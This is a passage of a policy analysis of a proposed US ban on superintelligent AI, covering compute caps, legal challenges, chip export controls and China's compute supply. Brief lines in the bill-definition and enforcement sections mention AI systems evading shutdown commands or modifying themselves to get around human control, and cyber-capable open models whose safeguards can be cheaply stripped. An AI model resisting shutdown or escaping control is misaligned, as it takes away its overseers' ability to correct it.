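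Estimates of *k* differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly developers reduce the computation needed for an ability that some model already has. Copying helps them do this. In an early example of distillation that Epoch AI cites, a small language model kept 97 per cent of a larger one's ability with 3 per cent of the training computation. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, it would be almost ten years before a capped run could match a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today. The high estimate is more relevant to whether a small team could reproduce what the banned companies had already built. Reaching an ability that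 no model has shown would probably be slower.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better methods. After adjusting for hardware and competition, the paper estimates a factor of about 3. Neither figure would be a sound basis for a training cap, because both track the price of running models rather than training them, though cheaper running would make automated research more affordable.

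A ban might also slow the fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If progress depends on larger runs, a cap that stops runs from growing also stops some of the efficiency gains.

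That evidence comes from small experiments, which the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI adds that better training data may explain much of the progress, and a team working under a cap could keep improving its data. Models also became more capable over the previous year without much growth in training computation. An American ban would lower *k* mainly by closing the laboratories that do the most research, but foreign developers would keep publishing methods that anyone in the United States could read. Under a ban, *k* could be closer to 2 than 10, but nobody has measured it in those conditions.

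### Which systems would be illegal?

A ban on superintelligence avoids the arithmetic, but officials would have to judge what a system can do. The first summary of the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That term usually means AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work, which is close to the summary's definition of superintelligence.

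A prosecutor could quote Brockman's remark, even though it was not a test result and executives have commercial reasons to praise their products. OpenAI would then have to argue in court that its model was less capable than its president had suggested. The later text of the bill makes that case harder to bring because it requires a system to exceed human performance, but it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks count. A model can outperform most professional programmers and still fail at tasks an office assistant does every day.

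The definition in S. 2938, the evaluation bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, is narrower. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a superintelligence would have to work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself to get around human control. A ban using this definition would exclude most ordinary products, but it would also allow a dangerous system that lacked any one of these traits.

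The phrase "can easily be modified" is also a problem because it makes a system's legality depend on what somebody else could do to it. A developer might sell a model that meets the definition only after a customer adds tools and trains it further. Congress could instead have the new department publish a list of forbidden systems, much as the government does for controlled drugs. Companies would then know which systems were banned, but officials could list a system only after somebody had built it or submitted plans for it.

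### What would happen to existing models and chips?

Sanders and Casar say the bill would have officials supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destruction would be hard to confirm because developers save many copies of a model during training and spread them across different machines. The largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

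Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. By Barnett's figures, a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a cluster of a few. If a company built a forbidden system before inspectors intervened, the government could no longer contain it by watching large data centres. A ban is therefore much easier to enforce before a dangerous system exists than afterwards.

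Existing chips pose less of a problem as long as their owners may keep running approved models. The government could leave the chips in place, register them and inspect them, much as the draft treaty proposes. Switching them off would be easier to verify but would also shut down the AI services that hospitals, software companies and government offices already use.

### Foreign models in American products

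A ban on development would not stop Americans from using models developed elsewhere, and they already use Chinese ones widely. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees said American companies had adopted Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American systems. Much of that use is hard to trace.

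Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so customs and payment records would not reveal their use of the models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

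A ban would be hard to apply to Anysphere's model, which Moonshot first trained in China and Anysphere then trained further. If American law counted only the computation done in the United States, companies could import a frontier model and improve it at home. If the law also counted Moonshot's computation, Anysphere would need to know how much Moonshot had used, which a foreign developer might not disclose.

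If American models stopped improving under a ban, Chinese ones could become the best available, and American companies would have a growing reason to use them. Americans could then download models that pose the danger the ban was meant to prevent. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars.

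The chairs recommend much less than an import ban. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and to have suppliers list the models in their products. As of October, the US government had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

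A government that banned foreign frontier models could enforce the rule against large companies, which have auditors and much to lose, but would have trouble enforcing it against individuals. Companies would need some time to switch. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, though it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairs compare the problem to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. Physical equipment is easier for officials to find than a model, however.

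### Challenges in court

Companies would probably ask a judge to suspend the ban on the day it took effect, arguing, among other things, that it was too vague. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because its definition of a violent crime was too uncertain. A 20-year sentence for building something that matches human ability "across a broad range of domains" would be open to the same objection, but a limit of 10²⁵ operations would not.

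A second challenge would rest on freedom of speech. A development ban would stop a company from making a model, whereas the dispute over publishing model weights concerns sharing a finished one. The government would argue that running chips is conduct rather than speech. Companies could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the creation of information as speech. Even if the First Amendment applied, the ban might survive. In January 2025 the court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, accepting the government's concern about China's access to users' data. But the case for an AI ban would rest more heavily on predictions about systems that did not yet exist.

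Owners of chips and data centres could also demand compensation, since the government may not take private property without paying. The closest precedent for a temporary pause favours the government. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it let Virginia order the destruction of diseased cedar trees without compensation to protect nearby apple orchards. That reasoning might extend to destroying a dangerous model. But the government would almost certainly have to pay if it seized the chips for its own use.

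### Penalties, witnesses and the military

Fines alone would do little to deter a frontier company. The minimum penalty in S. 2938, $1 million a day, comes to $365 million a year, less than 5 per cent of Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of the cost of one 200-megawatt campus. Prison is a stronger threat because a company cannot serve an executive's sentence. Prosecutors might hesitate to seek a company's dissolution because it would do so much damage. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later, too late to help its employees. Dissolving a company the size of Google would harm far more customers than Andersen's collapse did.

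Employees may be the government's best source of information. A frontier run needs many engineers, and the July statement suggests that some of them would be willing to help. Barnett recommends protecting whistleblowers, and Congress could pay them too. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers in large cases. But whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If AI systems did most of the work, a small team of loyal staff might be enough to run a project, and fewer people could report it.

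The armed forces would want an exemption. The Sanders–Casar summary forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence and lists no exception for the military. Courts often presume that "person" in a federal law does not include the government, so Congress would need to state whether the ban bound the Pentagon. If Congress exempted military work, contractors would keep the chips and expertise needed for frontier development, and the most advanced research might continue in secret. Without an exemption, inspectors would need access to classified sites. Barnett expects governments to resist such inspections, whether or not the sites contain anything forbidden.

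### Would the ban outlast an election?

Judging by AI's contribution to output so far, the economic cost of a ban looks smaller than the size of the industry suggests. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centre construction has raised American output by about 0.3 per cent. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, so much of the spending does not add to domestic production. Including the rise in share prices brings the figure to about 0.6 per cent. If both reversed, the economy would lose roughly what it had gained, and would lose it faster than it gained it.

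Furman's estimate leaves out productivity gains. These also appear small so far, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which finds that most firms use AI little or not at all. A ban on development would also not necessarily end data centre construction.

The prospective cost is much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment will average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, though this is total spending, including imports, and so is not comparable with Furman's figure. Lenders and shareholders have already committed money expecting AI to keep improving. A ban could cause them heavy losses within days, while voters would never see the disaster it was meant to prevent.

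The American public favours restraint on AI development but is less supportive of a complete stop. In September, 64 per cent of American adults, including 54 per cent of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast, while only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

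Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll that found much stronger backing for the Sanders–Casar bill itself, at 68 per cent of voters. But the sponsors had not yet unveiled the full bill, and nobody had lost savings or a job because of it. The support does cross party lines. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both oppose new data centres. A permanent ban on superintelligence with a limited pause seems more likely to keep that support than an open-ended halt to all frontier work.

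A ban would be hard to repeal, because its opponents would need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. A new president could weaken it much more easily by declining to enforce it. Trump did this with the TikTok law, which Congress had passed with large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld. From January 2025 he repeatedly postponed enforcement, for about a year in total, while negotiating a sale. A later president might still prosecute a frontier developer that broke the ban, but some companies would take the risk.

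A compute cap would need continuing political support even if nobody tried to repeal it. If *k* is 10, a cap left unchanged for two years permits models that would have needed a hundred times as much computation when the cap was set. Supporters would have to win a new vote each time they wanted to lower it, and opponents could weaken the ban just by blocking those votes. Congress could let the new department lower the cap without a vote, but a president who disliked the ban could choose a secretary who wouldn't do so.

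## What chip export controls add

A ban enforced only on American soil would leave a developer in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi free to train on American chips. Export controls extend the ban's reach by limiting who can get those chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it could apply the same rules to an American company that moved abroad. The rules have force because a few companies in a few friendly countries control the hardest steps in making a chip.

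### Who makes an AI chip

American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the processors. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. American and Japanese companies supply most of a chip factory's other equipment.

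The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, a stack of memory chips that sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

Chinese companies are working on every step, but they are well behind. The table's last column draws on Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

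| Step | Leading companies | Where | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022 |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Advanced Chinese machines are unlikely before 2030 |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
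| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT is only beginning to make HBM in volume |

The United States claims authority over some foreign steps in chip production through its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended this authority to more chipmaking equipment. New controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect the same month.

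### The rules in December 2026

Chinese customers may not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but since January 2026 they have been able to apply for an older model, the H200. BIS used to presume that it would refuse such sales, but under the rule in the Federal Register (2026) it now decides case by case. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chip and that the sale won't delay their orders. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses them remotely.

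The H200 is old but far from obsolete. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on chips from the H200's generation.

Few H200s have reached China so far. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American reluctance was not the main obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing staff to approve sales faster. Beijing also requires import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up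 to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. The American rule still presumes refusal for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so it is hard to meet both governments' conditions.

In May, BIS also confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are located. Officials disagreed over whether this closed a gap or restated existing law, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

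Until 19 November, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. A rule that took effect that day requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That equals about 760 H100s at the conversion rate in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A cluster of that size would need just over a year to complete a run at the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

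Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one for the threshold, and that a data centre can cross it by changing customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Stan (2026) adds in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, and that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

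The November rule regulates shipments of the chips rather than the service they provide, so it partly avoids the legal doubts about the June order against Anthropic.

Four bills in Congress would go further:

- The Remote Access Security Act would write the power to control remote use into law. The House passed it in January 2026.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.
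- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, and extend American rules to their companies if they did not.

The four bills, like the Sanders bills, will each lapse if not passed by 3 January 2027. The AI OVERWATCH Act would matter most to a national ban if the president disliked the ban and wanted to keep licensing exports.

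### China's four sources of compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies have bought legally, smuggled, made at home and rented abroad:

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
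| Rented abroad | 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models and reached nearly the same total. That total is almost three times the earlier figure of about one million chips owned by Chinese companies, mainly because the earlier figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

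The three kinds of chip inside China total about 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of a world stock of 20 million. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates from customs records that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

Counting China's legal chip imports in H100-equivalents understates their usefulness. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 does arithmetic slowly, but its fast memory makes it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. Chinese companies can serve customers with H20s and save faster chips for training.

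### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The median estimate used earlier, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total, excluding rented chips. Every smuggled chip leaves a lawful supply chain and ends up with a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends.

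For its supply-side estimate, Epoch AI first listed the smuggling cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that. In one, prosecutors accuse staff at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade, though the true share could be from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

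Epoch AI estimated sales at the Chinese end by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers by the chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each of which might sell between a couple of hundred and 12,000 chips. Adding an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged the two simulations to get its final estimate.

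The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are wide. The detection rate is based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. New evidence can also change the estimates quickly. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

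### How many chips do Chinese companies rent?

Nobody outside the cloud industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper figure, King starts with the 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, chips whose owners don't run cloud services and chips set aside for American frontier laboratories, among other exclusions. That leaves about 9 million that anyone might rent, and Chinese companies could use that much only if nobody else rented any. The lower figure adds up the deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it.

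Some known deals are large. The Carnegie Endowment describes a $1.2 billion contract that let Tencent use 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud company. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100s, nearly 50 times the new American threshold. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a training run can take place entirely inside one foreign data centre.

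If the November rule works, it could remove up to a third of China's compute and some of its best chips. By early December the rule had been in force for only two weeks, and BIS may still license some of the existing contracts, many of which run for five to seven years.

### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips, each roughly seven times as powerful, for a total of 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips will therefore provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

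Huawei's AI chip production still depends on foreign parts. An examination of its main 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and half will use a slower type of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

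The shortage is visible in data centre capacity. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

If Chinese memory production grows as fast as optimists hope, Huawei might make chips equal to between 12 and 18 million H100s in 2030. That would still be far less than Nvidia makes, but it would approach the whole world's stock at the end of 2025. A country trying to pass a leader that had stopped in 2026 would only need enough chips to go beyond what the leader had done by then, not as many as Nvidia makes in 2030.

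### What controls would do for a ban

The November rule would be a useful model for keeping a barred company from resuming work abroad. BIS could require a licence for any data centre that served a developer banned from frontier work, whatever the developer's nationality. The company might rent data-centre space in Norway or Brazil through a local partner, but whoever supplied it would risk losing access to new chips.

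Controls would also lengthen the time a rival needs to catch up. Suppose they leave China with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have, and compute is all that holds it back. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year, the controls delay China by about a year in reaching the level where America stopped. If they only halve it each year, the delay is 3.3 years. Chinese developers could shorten the delay by running their chips for longer or diverting them from serving customers, so these figures are closer to an upper limit.

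Relaxing the controls could undo much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also roughly double ChinaTalk's estimated total.

Finally, a country that had stopped frontier development first could offer access to chips in return for limits on Chinese training. The safest concession would be renting China chips in a third country, because the supplier could cut off access and inspectors could watch how the customer used them. The November rule created this option by requiring an American licence for large-scale renting. Finished chips, by contrast, would stay in China if the deal collapsed, and lithography machines would let China make its own chips for years.

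China might not offer much in exchange for chips alone. It restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington lifted its export ban in July 2025, and it has been slow to let in the H200. Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage now to protect its chip industry, although Chinese AI companies still prefer Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

### What controls cannot reach

If a ban began in 2027, export controls could limit only what China added to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents already there. If one developer could use all of these chips, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 16 days at the working speed assumed earlier. In practice, many companies share them, they differ in type, and most are in use serving customers. They will also wear out, and Nvidia does not repair smuggled ones.

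The US government claims legal authority over chips already in other foreign countries. The November rule applies when a data centre in Malaysia takes on a Chinese customer, even if the data centre's owner had no part in exporting the chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about older deployments contestable. Washington's main threat is to refuse future shipments, as it is with a barred company's foreign sites.

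The United States also cannot run the system alone. Dutch officials decide whether ASML may ship a machine, and Japanese officials do the same for their own equipment makers. Taiwan and South Korea have to investigate front companies that order processors or memory for Huawei. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington threaten foreign companies that use American technology. But their governments could tell them to ignore the rule, and the companies could gradually replace the American parts.

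Allies have some reason to cooperate while they believe the controls preserve a democratic lead in AI. But under an American ban, Washington would be asking the Netherlands to give up sales to slow China while America's own developers had stopped frontier work. A government that feared superintelligence might agree, but one that mainly wanted its allies to stay ahead of China might not.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

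Critics argue that export controls force China to build its own chip industry, which will eventually make the controls useless. When Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they have to use Huawei's, and their complaints help Huawei find and fix faults in its hardware and software. Better Huawei chips then attract more developers. Epoch AI considers this cycle plausible but says it has barely begun.

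Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines several hardware claims, including one by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. If each of those chips ran at half the speed of an H100, the cluster could complete a run at the Sanders–Casar threshold in about 12 days. China could therefore continue work that an American ban would forbid without matching Nvidia's chips.

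Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, has argued that China already has enough compute for frontier AI because it can link several times as many weaker chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. Using more chips can make up for weaker ones in a single cluster, and Huawei does build very large clusters, but this works poorly for a whole country because Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia.

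Chinese developers' experience also suggests that the controls hurt. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says the attempt delayed the model, though it also says the compute shortage pushed Chinese companies to use their hardware more efficiently. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, concludes that the shortage was holding them back.

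It is hard to know what China would have done without the controls. Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers long before the controls began in October 2022, and its limits on H20 and H200 imports show that it will protect them even when Washington allows the sales. But the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to support that policy, since any of them might suddenly lose its American supplier.

The argument is also much stronger for chips than for the machines that make them. Selling H200s would take customers from Huawei and might slow its progress, but selling advanced lithography machines would remove one of the main obstacles to better Chinese chips. Someone who accepts the critics' reasoning about chips should still want to restrict the machines.

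CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really meant to slow China's AI rather than its semiconductor industry. By that measure, they probably work for the rest of this decade, because they deny China more compute than it can add by building faster. The controls also encourage Chinese self-sufficiency in chips. That is a minor drawback for a ban meant to gain two or three years, but it could be decisive for one meant to last 20, because Washington would have no hardware to withhold if China had a fully independent supply chain.

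### What a ban at home would do to the controls

A ban could weaken the controls by taking away the chip makers' best customers. Suppose the United States buys 72 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, the same as its share of all AI compute since 2022. If a ban reduced that demand by a third, Nvidia would have about 5.5 million H100-equivalents a year to sell elsewhere, roughly twice all the compute that Chinese companies now own or rent. Nvidia's shareholders would press Washington to open the Chinese market, and officials worried about falling share prices and lost jobs might listen. BIS was hurrying H200 approvals even while American companies were buying chips as fast as they could.

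The January rule would offer only partial protection under a national ban. Its conditions about American supply would become easy to meet, because nobody in the United States would be waiting for chips. The cap on Chinese sales would tighten as American shipments fell, because it is half of the exporter's American shipments of the same product. But BIS wrote the cap without a vote in Congress and could remove it the same way.

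The foreign suppliers would face the same loss. TSMC and SK Hynix have expanded to meet American orders, and they would complain to their governments if those orders stopped. Some of the spare capacity might go to phones and ordinary computers, but Chinese chip designers would be eager to buy the rest.

How much chip demand fell would depend on the kind of ban. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, companies could keep buying chips to run existing models for a growing number of users. Nvidia would lose some sales but keep its main market, so it would have less reason to fight the controls. S. 4214 would leave chip makers with almost no customers at home or abroad, which would give them a strong reason to demand its repeal.

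### Controls on one rival or on everyone

Today's controls concentrate on China and a few other adversaries, with extra checks on countries through which chips might reach them. This keeps allies supplied and on the American side. But it also leaves many lawful routes by which chips can leave the United States and then disappear, as the Malaysian trade figures suggest. Under a ban, an AI company could also move to a friendly country that faces few restrictions.

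The export clause in S. 4214 would ban exports of AI hardware to every country without comparable laws. Smugglers could no longer hide a diverted shipment among thousands of legal ones, and a company that moved to London could not buy new American chips there.

The United States tried a milder worldwide rule in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into tiers. Each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as many if it adopted American-style controls. Chips in data centres run by approved American cloud companies did not count towards the limit. The Trump administration dropped the rule, including its controls on model weights, after foreign governments and the chip industry protested.

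Even that cap would have been too loose for a ban. A middle-tier country that pooled its 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold, in two months. S. 4214 is strict enough to prevent this with new chips, but it would punish the states whose help is most needed to enforce the controls. The Dutch government would be withholding chipmaking machines from China at the request of the United States, which would be refusing to sell chips to the Netherlands. Taiwan and South Korea would be in the same position, and they could supply new chip designers outside the United States.

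Congress could instead control how foreign data centres use their chips. Countries could import any number of chips if their data centre operators refused forbidden training runs and reported large customers. The November rule already makes suppliers check who the customers are. Extending the rule to cover what customers use the chips for would require inspectors to distinguish training from ordinary use in dozens of countries, which they cannot yet do reliably even in the United States.

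## How long the lead would last after the leader stopped

An American ban would delay the world's best AI for longer if other countries' developers were further behind when it began, and if more of their progress came from American work that the ban would end. Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about eight months. Nobody has directly measured how much these developers depend on American work, though a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan shows why that may matter as much as the gap.

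### The gap in 2026

On Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. A later Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models, a group that Chinese companies now lead, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

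The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests, estimated in the spring that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. In cyber security, it matched a four-month-old Claude model. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found recent Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

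Stanford University's AI Index suggests a much smaller gap. It put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and Business Today (2026) quotes its conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6 per cent gap in June, down from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent.

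Opinions differ most about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking of text models. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found the model well below the newest American ones on cyber tests. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that it is at least four months behind overall and probably six.

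### Why the estimates disagree

Two models can get similar scores on an easy test and still differ greatly in ability, because scores bunch together near the maximum. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can also train towards a public test, deliberately or because its questions have leaked into their data, which is hard to do with a private one. Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.2, ranked it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on CAISI's private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

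Measuring the gap in months has a different problem, because some months bring more progress than others. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were eight points behind. At the usual rate, the frontier would take seven months to gain eight points, but these models were only four months behind, so it must have been moving faster than usual. A shorter gap in months can therefore contain as much progress as a longer one did before.

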